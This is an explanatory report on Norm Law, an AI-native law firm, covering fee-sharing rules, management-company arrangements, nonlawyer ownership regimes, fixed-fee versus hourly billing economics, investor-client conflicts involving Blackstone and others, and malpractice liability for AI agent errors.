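| Flat annual fee | $6 million | $6 million | Allowed |
| Company's costs ($5 million) plus 20% | $6 million | $6 million | Allowed |
| 30% of the firm's revenue | $6 million | $6.6 million | Forbidden |
| Two-thirds of the firm's profit before the fee | $6 million | $7.3 million | Forbidden |

With a share of revenue, the company collects an extra $600,000 for no extra work, and with a share of profit it collects over $1.3 million. Either arrangement would give it a good reason to push the lawyers to charge more. The flat fee and the cost-based fee don't give it that reason.

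New York's closest authority is the New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1289* (2025), which concerns a lawyer who planned a business that would submit companies' annual tax filings and pay its technology developer a percentage of revenue. The committee concluded that this would break Rule 5.4 if the business were a law firm, because such payments are thought to encourage the developer to influence the firm to raise its fees improperly. The business could pay the percentage only if it was selling nonlegal services and its customers understood that. Norm Law is a law firm, so the same reasoning would rule out paying Norm Ai a percentage of its revenue or profit. These opinions are advisory, but New York lawyers would be taking a considerable risk by ignoring one so close to their own case.

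A fixed number can still cause problems. A company that earns 20% on top of its costs has a reason to let the costs grow. A flat fee can also turn into a share of profit at renewal. If the company saw that the firm had made $3 million and raised next year's fee from $6 million to $8.9 million, it would take nearly all the profit without the contract mentioning a percentage. This is one reason *Everything Old Is New Again* (Rich, Porte and colleagues, 2025) advises that the fee match fair market value. Norm Ai sells agents to in-house teams, so the prices it charges them offer at least a rough comparison.

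A charge of $30,000 per matter would be harder to classify. The total would rise with the number of matters the firm takes on but not with the price of each one, so the company would have some reason to want more clients but no reason to want higher prices.

### What is public about the contract between Norm Ai and Norm Law

Norm Ai says on its website that Norm Law is an independent law firm, that Norm Ai supplies it with technology and services, and that Norm Law's licensed attorneys provide all the legal advice. This describes a lawful arrangement but includes none of its terms.

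On 22 October 2025, shortly before the law firm's launch, the technology company, Nomos AI, Inc., applied to register "NORM LAW" as a name for legal software, according to Gleanmark's *NORM LAW Trademark*. Gleanmark lists the application as pending, after the trademark office asked in March 2026 for more information and clearer wording. Because the technology company is claiming the name, at least for software, the law firm might have to find a new one if the two separated.

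John Nay's position at the firm is less clear. The hosts of AI and the Future of Law introduced him as chief executive of both Norm Ai and Norm Law. New York bars nonlawyers from being officers of a law firm or holding positions of similar responsibility, so he could run Norm Law only if he were a lawyer. The hosts may have been imprecise. In the same interview, Nay described Norm Law as a separate, affiliated firm, and its chairman is Mike Schmidtberger.

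The contract itself is not public. Nor have Norm Ai and Norm Law disclosed:

- how much Norm Law pays Norm Ai, or whether the fee is flat, cost-based or something else
- how long the contract runs and how either side can end it
- which partners own Norm Law, and in what proportions
- who would keep the agents trained on a client's past deals if the contract ended
- whether Norm Ai has lent the firm money or covered any of its costs

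Some of the Series C money is meant for hiring at Norm Law, but Norm Ai can't buy a stake in the firm. It could instead lend the firm money at a fixed rate of interest, charge it less for technology in the early years, or spend the money on engineers so that the firm needs fewer associates. Any of these could be lawful, but a loan so large that the firm couldn't operate without it would give Norm Ai a good deal of influence.

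### Where nonlawyers can own a law firm

Some places let investors own a law firm directly, usually through an alternative business structure (ABS), a licensed law firm that nonlawyers may partly or wholly own.

| Place | What a nonlawyer may own | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Part or all of a licensed ABS | Open, with rules tightened in March |
| Utah | A stake in a business approved for the sandbox | A temporary pilot |
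| District of Columbia | A stake in a firm where the owner also works | Court considering modest changes |
| England and Wales | Part or all of a licensed ABS | Established |
| Puerto Rico | Up to 49% of a law office | Allowed since January |
| Washington State | Depends on the approved business model | Pilot, with two applications by March |

Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4 in January 2021 and began licensing ABS firms. In February 2026 the *Arizona Republic* published an investigation into how well the system protects consumers, which also raised concerns about companies that use an Arizona licence to reach clients in states where nonlawyer ownership is still illegal. The next month the Arizona Supreme Court amended its rules to emphasise that the scheme must benefit people and organisations in Arizona. The D.C. Bar describes both events in a report attached to the D.C. Court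 of Appeals' *Notice* (2026).

An Arizona licence would not solve Norm Ai's problem, because most of Norm Law's practice is in New York. The Second Circuit has noted that a lawyer who practises in several states must in effect follow the strictest state's rules. Since 10 November 2025 (Ezel, *NYSBA 2026-02-04*, 2026), however, New York has allowed its lawyers to divide a fee with a firm that has nonlawyer owners, if the firm's home jurisdiction permits such owners and they don't interfere with the New York lawyer's judgement. The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 1291* (2026) adds that a New York lawyer may hold a financial interest in an ABS that provides legal services where this is lawful. Norm Law could therefore work with an Arizona ABS and divide fees with it, but could not become one.

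Utah chose a regulatory sandbox, in which the regulator monitors approved businesses as they try out services that the ordinary rules would prohibit. The Utah Supreme Court opened it in 2020 and in 2021 extended it to August 2027. Stanford Law School's *Relaxing the Ban on Non-Lawyer Ownership* describes one participant, Rasa Legal, whose founder raised outside funding to build software that helps people clear their criminal records. Rasa charges around $500, compared with a reported $2,000 to $3,000 for a traditional lawyer. This is good evidence that outside capital can lower prices for simple consumer services, but little evidence about complex work for investment firms, which can already afford lawyers.

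Since 1991 the District of Columbia has allowed nonlawyers to be owners of a law firm, but only if they work in the firm and help it provide legal services. Providing legal services must also be the firm's sole purpose. In April 2026 the D.C. Bar proposed requiring only that it be the "principal" purpose, which would let the firm sell related services as well. Firms with nonlawyer owners would have to register and tell clients about those owners, who would have to take a course on the professional rules. The D.C. Court of Appeals, which makes the decision, invited comments until 12 August.

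Norm Law opened its Washington office that same month, but neither the present exception nor the proposal would let Khosla, a venture fund, buy a share of the firm. Both exclude private equity and passive investment, according to *What You Need to Know About Proposed Changes to Rules* (Soysal, Mason and Carroll, 2026). An AI engineer who worked on a D.C. firm's cases could become a part-owner.

England and Wales have the most developed system of nonlawyer ownership, which Parliament permitted in the Legal Services Act 2007. Legal Reader notes that American critics of Rule 5.4 often point out that the decline in standards some predicted did not follow. English regulators have also accepted law firms built around AI. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) names Garfield, which handles small claims and debt recovery, as the first regulated by the Solicitors Regulation Authority.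 If Norm Law's recruitment in London leads to an English firm, that firm could in principle take outside shareholders, though it would have to stay separate from the New York partnership.

Puerto Rico's new rule would be a poor fit for Norm Ai because it lets a nonlawyer own up to 49% of a law office but bars that owner from providing services to it.

### Does an MSO follow the rule or get around it?

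Lawyers who defend MSOs say firms have used similar arrangements for decades. Rich and colleagues trace them to New Hampshire ethics opinion 1989-90, which let a law firm lease its lawyers from a company owned by nonlawyers. Committees in Michigan, Connecticut, Texas, Ohio and New York City later accepted comparable arrangements for payroll and staffing. They set much the same conditions each time: the lawyers had to control the legal work, the company had to stay away from confidential information it didn't need, and its pay could not depend on legal fees. North Carolina approved a management company for law firms in 2001. A federal bankruptcy court in Mississippi also found no illegal fee sharing in a firm's dealings with an MSO, and compared paying the MSO to paying any other outside vendor.

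Texas has issued the fullest guidance. In Opinion 706, published in February 2025, the state's ethics committee considered a company that would provide a law firm with marketing, payroll and technology in return for a percentage of the firm's revenue. The committee rejected the percentage fee but said lawyers may own shares in such a company if it doesn't practise law. Holland & Knight's *Ethics Guidance Lags Private Equity's Interest in Legal Field* (2026) reported in February that other states had mostly issued no formal guidance on MSOs and were not examining them unless asked.

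In *Law Firm MSOs and Legal Ethics Regulations* (2025), Rich, Porte and Brahin write that they receive questions about the ethics of MSOs almost daily. Rich works at Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises on these deals. All three lawyers have a commercial interest in the answer, although the opinions they cite do support them on payroll and administration.

Those opinions fit Norm Ai less well, because running a payroll does not require access to client documents. Texas bars MSOs from any confidential client information, according to Holland & Knight's *Law Firm Structure & Regulation Heat Map*. Norm Ai's agents need that information to work, and its legal engineers build each client's past deals into them. New York's treatment of outside suppliers is a better precedent. The comments to its Rule 5.3 let a firm send client documents out for printing, hire a company to build a database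 for a lawsuit and store files with an internet service, as long as the lawyers make reasonable efforts to protect the information and supervise the work. Norm Ai's legal case in New York is therefore strongest if it is a supplier of this kind, with tools that the lawyers understand and can overrule.

Critics of outside investment mainly worry about control. *Selling Out* (2023), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform, part of a business lobby group, defends Rule 5.4 as protecting clients' confidentiality and lawyers' loyalty and independent judgement. The paper opposes direct investment in law firms, but the same concern applies to an MSO that a firm can't operate without. If a company supplies the technology, the engineers and possibly the name, the partners may find it hard to refuse what the company wants, even though they own the whole firm.

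Norm's descriptions of itself give this argument some support. Besides stating that it aims to build firms as well as technology, Norm says on its "About" page that it shapes "how experts apply their judgment". The founder's note on the same page describes Norm Law as a firm whose people and AI "inextricably depend on, and improve, each other". A company trying to show that it was only a supplier would not choose this language. Still, marketing copy is weak evidence of who makes decisions at the firm. Rule 5.4 prohibits telling a lawyer what to advise, which is also different from designing the software the lawyer uses.

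New York's Rule 5.6 gives the lawyers some protection by forbidding agreements that restrict where a lawyer may practise after leaving a firm or whom the lawyer may represent. If Norm Ai put improper pressure on a partner such as Schmidtberger, he could leave, and his clients could follow him. Investors in an ordinary company can usually place much tighter restrictions on its key people. However, a partner who left would lose access to the agents, so leaving would be harder for partners whose practices depend more on them.

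State legislatures have begun to act on the critics' concerns. They mostly have in mind injury lawsuits and other contingency-fee work, in which the lawyer takes a share of what the client wins.

- **California:** AB 931, enacted in October 2025, stops law firms with nonlawyer partners from sharing contingent fees in California matters. A further bill, AB 2305, would void contract terms that let investors interfere with lawyers' decisions in litigation. Holland & Knight still listed it as a proposal on 10 September 2026.
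- **Colorado:** HB26-1421, signed on 4 June 2026, forbids paying an MSO an amount that depends on a law firm's fees, revenue, profits or case results. It expressly allows fixed and hourly fees.
- **Illinois:** Public Act 104-0801, signed on 7 August 2026, covers firms with revenue below $300 million a year and firms that rely on contingency fees. It prohibits MSO fees based on revenue or profits and stops MSOs from controlling staffing or client records.

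AB 931 should barely affect Norm Law, which has no disputes practice and agrees on its prices in advance. Colorado's law helps the affiliated model by confirming that a flat fee is lawful, but according to Holland & Knight's summary, it also bars an MSO from taking part in setting the firm's fees. Norm Ai would need to be careful there, because its own website advertises outcome-based pricing as a feature of the service.

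Illinois would be the most difficult of the three. According to Holland & Knight, the act defines indirect fee splitting as any fee paid out of a law firm's revenues. Read literally, that definition would cover office rent, so courts will probably have to narrow it. Norm Law has only a few dozen lawyers and staff, so it is almost certainly below the revenue threshold and would have to comply if it practised in Illinois.

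Other reformers would drop the ban and regulate outside owners openly. The Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers, a group of legal ethics specialists, argues in its *Report Regarding Proposed Revisions to ABA Model Rule 5.4* (2024) that lawyers can remain independent when nonlawyers are involved. Stanford Law School adds that the profit motive is already central to large law firms, which measure themselves by profits per partner. Licensing also allows more oversight than the MSO route. An Arizona ABS has to apply to a regulator, which can refuse or discipline it, whereas a law firm and an MSO can sign a private contract that no regulator reviews unless somebody complains. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that these relationships are generally not public and that nobody can track their number.

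The Illinois act addresses part of this secrecy by requiring a firm that has an agreement with an MSO to disclose the agreement and its material terms in every client contract. New York has no equivalent requirement for Norm Law, but a client of Blackstone's size can ask to see the same terms before it hires the firm.

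## What changes when a law firm charges by outcome instead of by the hour?

Norm Law agrees on a price with the client before it starts work. Most large American law firms instead bill the hours each lawyer records on a matter at that lawyer's hourly rate. The difference matters more now that AI can shorten the work, because saving time lowers an hourly bill but does not change an agreed price.

### How hourly billing pays for a large firm

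A large law firm is usually organized as a pyramid. A few partners own the firm and bring in clients, and a larger number of salaried lawyers, called associates, do most of the drafting, research and document review. The partners make much of their money by charging clients several times what an associate's hour costs the firm.

Suppose an associate bills 1,800 hours a year and costs the firm $540,000 in pay, office space and support, or $300 per billed hour. At a rate of $900, the associate brings in $1.62 million and leaves $1.08 million for the partners, so a partner with four such associates gains $4.32 million a year. These numbers are invented, but the rate is realistic. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which uses financial results from 184 US firms, put the average lawyer's standard rate in 2025 above $1,000 an hour at the 100 largest firms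 and at about $600 at other firms.

AI is good at the drafting and review that keep associates busy, so law firms that use it have fewer hours to bill. Clio, a legal software company quoted in Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*, gives the example of a task that shrinks from five hours to one, which cuts an hourly client's bill for that task by 80%.

A firm can try to recover the money by raising its rates. In an example from Thomson Reuters, a brief that used to take ten hours now takes five. The firm would have to double its rate to earn the same fee, and it could argue that the remaining hours involve more analysis and are worth more. Thomson Reuters found that firm leaders weren't making this argument with any confidence, because they worried about justifying the rates they already charge.

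The other way is to fill the saved time with new work, which was plentiful in 2025. The average firm in the Thomson Reuters data worked 1.9% more billable hours than the year before, raised its rates by 7.3% and increased its profit by 13%. Thomson Reuters attributes the extra demand to trade wars and regulatory upheaval, so 2025 is a poor guide to what would happen if AI cut a firm's hours and no new work arrived.

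Data from Clio, whose customers are mostly smaller firms, suggest the same. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) projects that lawyers will record 42% of their working day as billable in 2026, up from 39% in 2025. At firms that use AI, 64% of legal professionals said it had helped revenue, compared with 36% a year earlier. Clio sells AI to law firms, so it has an interest in that result. Still, AI could plausibly reduce what a firm earns from one hourly matter without reducing what it earns overall, as long as other clients want the hours saved.

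Norm Law has kept a small group of associates, who review the agents' work first. Schmidtberger, the firm's chairman, told Wooff that removing them would waste the AI's efficiency because partners would have to handle every minor task themselves.

### What Norm Law means by an outcome

The phrase "outcome-based" could describe several kinds of fee, which divide the risk differently.

| Fee | What the client pays for | Who bears the cost of extra work |
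|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | A defined piece of work, at a price agreed in advance | The firm |
| Subscription | A range of services each month | The firm, up to any limit in the contract |
| Success fee | An extra payment if, for example, a deal closes | Depends on the basic fee |
| Contingent fee | A share of what the client wins, and nothing if the client loses | The firm |

Norm Law charges fixed fees. John Nay told AI and the Future of Law that the firm sets a price for each unit of work, such as a deal or an agreement to review, and often bases it on what the client has paid for similar work. He said the firm "primarily" charges this way, while Wooff reported that it charges only per deal and never by the hour. Neither account mentions success or contingent fees.

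An outcome is therefore a finished piece of work, whether or not the result is good for the client. This is probably safer for deals, because a lawyer who earned a bonus only if a merger closed would have a reason to play down a problem that ought to stop it.

Other firms built around AI charge in different ways. In Wooff's survey, Covenant, which advises private-market investors, charges a fixed fee for an automated review of investment documents and then bills by the hour for its lawyers' further work. Three Points Law, which advises young technology companies, charges a fixed monthly retainer. Pierson Ferdinand has no associates but still bills most clients by the hour, at lower rates than its large competitors. Stanford CodeX's *Mathew Kerbis* (2026) summarises a talk by a legal entrepreneur who divides subscriptions into tiers by whether the client does the work alone, with a lawyer's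 help or not at all.

### The same matter under two kinds of fee

A hypothetical matter needs 100 hours of lawyers' time at $900 an hour. AI cuts that to 40 hours. Each hour costs the firm $300, as in the earlier example, and the AI costs $4,000 per matter. The table compares hourly billing with a fixed fee of $60,000. The last row covers a matter that takes 120 hours even with AI, perhaps because the other side keeps reopening points that seemed settled.

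| Matter | Hours | Hourly: client pays | Hourly: firm's profit | Fixed fee: client pays | Fixed fee: firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| With AI | 40 | $36,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $44,000 |
| With AI, overrun | 120 | $108,000 | $68,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |

Adopting AI lowers the hourly firm's profit on this matter by $40,000 and raises the fixed-fee firm's by $14,000. The hourly firm would have to charge $1,900 an hour to keep its old profit on 40 hours of work.

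A fixed fee of $60,000 is a third less than the old bill, but $24,000 more than the client would pay an hourly firm that used AI equally well and kept its rate the same. If every matter takes either 40 or 120 hours, the fixed fee is cheaper on average only when more than a third of matters take 120. The fixed fee partly insures the client against a long matter. It also gives the firm a reason, which the hourly firm lacks, to get the work down to 40 hours.

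This assumes that the firm can use the 60 saved hours elsewhere or employ fewer lawyers. If the associates sit idle, the firm still pays them, and its fixed-fee profit with AI falls to $26,000, which is less than it made without AI. An established firm with hundreds of associates therefore can't get the full benefit just by changing how it charges, while a new firm that never hired them can.

An overrun hurts only the fixed-fee firm, which loses $300 for each extra hour, while the hourly firm makes another $600. Nay called pricing legal work in advance a "really hard thing to solve" and said that Norm Law for now avoids matters whose scope neither side can predict. It also seeks long relationships with large clients, so that short and long matters average out. In the example, if one matter in four overran, the average profit would still be $38,000. The firm would lose money on a single matter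 only if it took more than about 187 hours.

With a fixed price, clients and firms also argue less about how long the work took and more about what the price included. LexisNexis (2025) recommends that fixed-fee contracts list the work they include and exclude, and contain a change-order clause, which sets out how the price changes if the work changes. This clause protects the firm, but a client who has to pay for every change loses much of the certainty that made the fixed fee attractive.

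### Do Norm Law's incentives match its clients'?

Norm Ai argues that outcome pricing aligns Norm Law's interests with its clients'. In its funding announcement, it contrasted the firm with traditional law firms, which earn more when they bill more hours, and with AI model providers, which earn more when customers use more tokens (the small pieces of text in which providers measure use).

The claim about law firms is partly right. A fixed fee removes the reward for slow work and, as Nay pointed out, lets clients call with questions at no extra charge. But it does not determine who keeps the savings from AI. In the example, if better agents cut the matter from 40 hours to 20 and the price stayed at $60,000, the firm's profit would rise from $44,000 to $50,000 and the client would gain only speed.

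Norm Ai says on its website that clients benefit as AI makes repeatable work cheaper. They will if they negotiate a lower price or can credibly threaten to go elsewhere. To do either, they need to know roughly what the work costs the firm, and an itemised hourly bill shows this much better than a fixed price does. This matters because Norm Law usually starts from past fees, which mostly reflect what the work cost before AI. A client like Blackstone can ask several firms for quotes, but a smaller client with one deal every few years has less to compare.

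Bloomberg Government's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* argues that large partnerships will tend to use AI to raise profits at existing prices because they focus on profits per partner. Norm Law's partners could do the same with a fixed fee. Their firm differs from a large one mainly because it has no large group of junior lawyers to keep busy. It is also young and needs clients, so it has good reason to offer lower prices.

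The contrast with model providers is weaker. A provider earns more when customers use more tokens, but customers decide how much to use and can switch to a cheaper model. Charging by use can even support the same claim Norm Ai makes for fixed fees. Junestrand (2026), in *We just raised another $550 million*, writes that customers of his legal AI company, Legora, pay according to how much work the software does, and that this keeps the company's interests in line with theirs. Sellers have a reason to encourage too much use when they charge for it and to do too little work when the price is fixed.

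The main danger of a fixed fee in legal work is that the firm will do too little. Suppose the lawyers in the example skip ten of their 40 hours, all of them spent on checking. The client receives a document that looks the same, and the firm's profit rises by $3,000, whereas under hourly billing it would fall by $6,000. Running a second agent to check the first also reduces profit under a fixed fee, because the firm can't charge the client extra for it.

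Repeat business gives a firm a strong reason not to skimp on work. If a client sends 20 matters a year, skipping ten hours on each gains the firm $60,000 annually. But the client is worth $880,000 a year in profit, or $4.4 million over five years, so a year of skimping would lose money on average if it raised the chance of losing the client by even 1.4 percentage points. This calculation is relevant to Norm Law because it prefers long relationships. The firm is also new and sells to a small circle of investment institutions, where news of a serious mistake would spread quickly, and a client who loses money through careless work can sue for malpractice.

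These pressures work only if somebody finds the mistake. A badly drafted clause in a fund's documents may do no harm until investors have a dispute years later, long after the firm has collected its fee. Clients with strong in-house teams can check samples of the work, and any client can ask for a contract that specifies which checks the attorneys will do. Hourly billing has the opposite fault, since it pays for unnecessary checks, but a client worried mainly about a rare and expensive error might reasonably prefer it.

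### Are clients paying less because of AI?

In 2025, only 7% of surveyed in-house professionals had noticed a lower total cost for their matters, and 6% said that firms had offered new pricing models because of AI, according to Best Law Firms' *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real*. The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC), which represents in-house lawyers, and Everlaw, which sells software for handling evidence, surveyed 657 people. ACC also reported that 59% did not know whether their law firms were using generative AI on their work.

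The answers were very different a year later, when Everlaw and the research company Wakefield surveyed 300 in-house professionals in the United States. Pasternak (2026) reported in *New Research* that 13% described the savings from their outside firms' use of AI as significant, 56% as moderate and 23% as slight, while only 8% had seen none.

Some of that change is probably real, because AI improved a great deal over the year and more clients now know that their firms use it. But the surveys used different samples and questions, so the gap between them does not measure the change. "Moderate" might mean 3% to one lawyer and 30% to another. Everlaw also sells AI tools to legal departments. In its survey, 54% of respondents said they had already sent less work to outside firms because of AI, and a client can save money that way without any firm lowering its prices.

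Financial records make law firms look less generous. Thomson Reuters found that clients paid less per hour on average in 2025 than in 2024, even though firms raised their rates, because clients moved work to smaller firms that in many cases charged 40% less. Thomson Reuters does not attribute the saving to AI. Law360 Pulse's *AI Costs Outpace Budget Gains For In-House Legal Teams* reports that in-house leaders were still complaining about rising outside counsel fees when they planned their 2027 budgets.

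Clients may not be pressing firms very hard for savings from AI. In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*, a Norton Rose lawyer says her clients do not explicitly ask where AI has saved them money, though she believes the request is implied. AI has probably made some matters cheaper, but no survey or billing record here shows that it has lowered clients' total legal bills.

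Norm Law has not published its prices or any comparison with what its clients paid before. Kurt Chauviere of Blackstone, which has invested in Norm Ai, said in Norm Ai's announcement that Norm shares its gains from AI with clients, but he gave no figures.

### How far fixed fees have spread

Flat fees are still uncommon among smaller American firms. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes billing records from more than 60,000 mostly US firms that use software from the company 8am. Flat fees made up 15% of invoices in the first half of 2026, down from 16% a year earlier. Of these firms, 47.7% billed only by the hour and 10.3% charged only flat fees.

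These are records of actual bills, so they are better evidence than a survey of opinions. But the 8am report counts any firm with 11 or more employees as large, so it reveals little about the firms that Norm Law competes with. Counting invoices also understates how common flat fees are if an hourly matter produces a bill every month and a flat-fee matter produces only one.

The use of flat fees varies mostly by type of work. They accounted for 87.7% of invoices at firms handling traffic cases and 64% at immigration firms, where matters are routine and fairly predictable. They accounted for only 10% at business and corporate firms, the category closest to Norm Law's practice. Norm Law is betting that agents and careful selection can make a large part of corporate work predictable enough to price in advance.

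Britain and Ireland appear to have moved much further away from hourly billing than the United States. Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026) reports that fixed or flat fees cover 53% of matters there and hourly billing covers 32%. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Clio counts matters while 8am counts invoices.

In Clio research described by Law360, more than half of the largest American firms had changed their pricing in response to AI, while 86% of solo practitioners and 78% of small firms had not. However, a change in pricing could mean either a higher hourly rate or a fixed fee.

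In-house lawyers expect much faster movement. In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), 47% predicted that outcome-based pricing would overtake hourly billing within three years, and 81% within five. Such forecasts have a poor record. According to the 8am report that Ambrogi covered, the legal industry has been predicting a shift away from the billable hour for most of the past decade.

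## Who answers for mistakes and conflicts of interest?

Norm Law's attorneys answer to the client for everything the firm delivers, including work that an AI agent drafted. Norm Ai, which builds the agents, does not owe the firm's clients the same duty, and what it owes Norm Law depends on their private contract. Some of Norm Law's clients also own shares in Norm Ai, which makes it harder to determine whom the firm may act against.

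### Investors who are also clients

| Organisation | Stake in Norm Ai | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | Invested $50 million in 2025 and joined the Series C | Uses the software; client of Norm Law |
| Bain Capital and its venture arm | Joined the Series C and earlier funding | Uses the software; client of Norm Law |
| Coatue | Led the first three rounds and joined the Series C | Client of Norm Law |
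| Fenwick | Joined the Series C | Norm Ai's lawyer on the round |

Norm Ai lists Blackstone as a Series C participant, but Fenwick's list leaves it out without explanation. Blackstone owns a stake whether or not it joined this round, because it invested earlier.

Blackstone's investment in Norm Ai probably does little to change how it behaves as a client of Norm Law. Suppose, hypothetically, that Blackstone owns 5% of Norm Ai. If it overpaid Norm Law by $100,000, its share would be $5,000 even if the whole sum became profit at Norm Ai, so it would still do better to bargain for a low price. Other clients have more reason to worry, because they may negotiate with Blackstone through a law firm that relies on a company Blackstone partly owns.

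Start-ups could face this problem with Bain Capital. Matt Harris said in Norm Ai's announcement that Norm Law's work on deals benefits both his firm and the companies it has invested in. A venture fund and a start-up often have the same interests after the fund invests, but their interests are opposed while they negotiate the share price, so the start-up then needs a lawyer with no loyalty to the fund. Justin Rattigan, formerly the top lawyer at Bain Capital's venture arm, and Lindsey Savage, formerly of Blackstone, also owe continuing duties to their old employers. Neither may act against that employer in a substantially related matter without its consent.

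Fenwick's two roles fall under the ABA's Model Rule 1.8, which covers business deals between lawyers and their clients. As an investor, Fenwick gained from a low share price, but as Norm Ai's lawyer it had to help the company get a high one. The rule allows such an investment if the terms are fair and the lawyer explains them in writing. The lawyer must also advise the client in writing to consider consulting another lawyer, allow time for that, and get the client's signed consent. Khosla led the round, so Fenwick probably paid a price that someone else negotiated, which would make the terms easier to defend.

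### Could Norm Law act against Blackstone?

Suppose Norm Law is preparing securities filings for Blackstone when a pension fund asks the firm to negotiate an unrelated purchase of an office building from Blackstone.

Under the ABA's Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict if representing one client is directly adverse to another client, or if there is a significant risk that the lawyer's own interests, or duties to somebody else, will materially limit the work for a client. New York words its rule differently, but the result here would probably be the same.

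The pension fund's purchase would be directly adverse to Blackstone, even though the building has nothing to do with the filings. The official comments on the rule give almost the same example: a lawyer may not represent the seller of a business against a buyer who is the lawyer's client in another matter, unless both consent. Norm Law could therefore accept the work only if:

- it reasonably believed that it could represent both clients competently and diligently
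- no law prohibited the representation
- it would not be acting for both of them in a lawsuit against each other
- both gave informed consent, confirmed in writing

To give informed consent, the pension fund should know that Blackstone is the firm's client and owns part of Norm Ai, and that Norm Ai's agents would work on the purchase. What the fund should know also depends on what other work the firm does for Blackstone.

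| Norm Law's work for Blackstone | May it act for the pension fund? |
|---|---|
| None, now or in the past | Probably yes; it should disclose Blackstone's investment and may need the pension fund's consent |
| Unrelated filings | Yes, if both consent |
| Other property sales, which have shown the firm how low Blackstone will go | Only if both consent and the firm can keep that knowledge away from the pension fund's team; otherwise it must decline |
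| The sale of this building | No, because the two sides want opposite things from the same negotiation |

Property sales would be the hardest case. The pension fund's attorneys would want to use what the firm knows about Blackstone's prices, but the duty of confidentiality would forbid it. If Blackstone also refused to let the firm disclose enough for the pension fund to understand the problem, the firm could not properly ask the fund for consent.

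ICSC's *Seminar 11 Count on Consent Materials*, written for a shopping-centre industry conference, says that a lawyer can usually negotiate against a current client with consent, but that whether consent is enough may depend on how hostile the negotiation is likely to be. It calls these questions among the most unsettled in the law of conflicts.

Under the comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.7*, lawyers should begin by identifying the client. This matters with a group like Blackstone, which manages many funds that own many companies. A lawyer who represents one company in a group does not automatically represent the others, so Norm Law might be free to act against a business that a Blackstone fund owns. Blackstone could prevent that by requiring the firm, in its contract, to treat the whole group as one client.

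Blackstone could also refuse consent, and Norm Law would then have to turn the pension fund away. It could not drop Blackstone to take on the fund, because courts generally don't let a firm avoid a conflict by dropping a client. Large law firms reduce the problem by asking experienced clients to consent in advance to future conflicts on unrelated matters. Norm Law probably needs such agreements more than most, because its clients are investment firms that regularly buy from, lend to and invest alongside one another.

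Norm Law could reply, correctly, that Blackstone's investment in its supplier, Norm Ai, gives Blackstone no ownership of the law firm. That answers the worry that Blackstone controls the firm. Lawyers also often act against banks that lend to them. At the Series C price, $50 million would buy about 4% of Norm Ai. Blackstone presumably holds a minority stake, but its size is unknown because Blackstone bought most or all of its shares earlier at an undisclosed price.

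The reply does not remove the need for consent while Blackstone is a client. Norm Ai is also much more important to the firm than a bank would be. Nay wrote in January 2026 that Norm Ai had developed the process Norm Law uses to tailor and supervise its agents. An attorney might hesitate to anger one of Norm Ai's largest backers. The risk is small in most deals, but telling the other client about the investment takes almost no effort.

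### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

If an agent misses a clause in a contract and the customer loses $10 million, how much the customer can recover depends largely on whether it hired Norm Law or only bought the software.

A law firm owes its clients the skill and care that lawyers ordinarily provide. In New York, a client who sues for malpractice must prove that the lawyer fell below this standard and that the failure caused the loss. A mistake by the agent would not be enough by itself, so the court would ask whether a reasonable attorney would have caught it, or would have relied on the agent for that task at all. If the court sided with the client, the firm would owe the full $10 million.

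Software vendors usually promise much less. Their contracts commonly disclaim any guarantee of accuracy and cap liability at about a year's fees. A customer that paid $500,000 a year on such terms could recover at most $500,000 for the same error by the same agent. It might recover nothing, because its own lawyers made the final decision.

Norm Law cannot cap its malpractice liability in a similar way. ABA Rule 1.8 allows lawyers to limit that liability in advance only if an independent lawyer represents the client in making the agreement, and New York's version forbids such limits altogether. The firm's clients therefore have a protection that buyers of the software probably don't.

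LawNext wrote that the affiliated model puts the company's AI "directly on the hook" for the quality of the work. Legally, Norm Law is more directly responsible than Norm Ai, because a client who hired only the firm would have no contract with the company. Norm Law might recover some of its loss from Norm Ai, depending on the contract between them. In the earlier example of a law firm and its supplier, the yearly fee was $6 million. If Norm Ai's contract capped its liability at that amount, Norm Law and its insurer would bear the other $4 million of a $10 million loss.

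The partner in charge could also be personally liable. New York's rule covers mistakes by people whom a partner directly supervises. An AI agent is not a person, so the partner's liability for its errors probably depends on how carefully the partner chose, instructed and checked it.

Malpractice insurance matters because a young firm with few assets may be unable to pay a large claim, even when its duty of care is clear. New York does not require lawyers to carry this insurance. If Norm Law had $5 million of cover, again an invented figure, a client with a $10 million loss would have to seek the rest from the firm's assets and the partner at fault. Before hiring the firm, a large client can ask what the policy limit is, whether defense costs reduce it, and whether the policy excludes losses from AI.

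A client can also lose a claim by suing too late. New York generally allows three years to sue for legal malpractice, counted from when the lawyer makes the mistake, not when the client discovers it. The period pauses while the lawyer keeps working for the client on the same matter. If a faulty clause first causes a dispute in the fifth year, the client might therefore have no claim.

Court decisions from 2025 and 2026 offer only indirect guidance on these questions. In *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) observed in February 2026 that most published decisions on generative AI concerned lawyers' misuse of it. Many involve citations to invented cases, for which judges impose sanctions. In June, an appeals court ordered a Michigan lawyer to pay actual damages and expenses after he relied on invented precedents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use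 Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026). His client sought a new trial but did not get one. The order punished the lawyer's conduct in court but did not decide what he owed his client.

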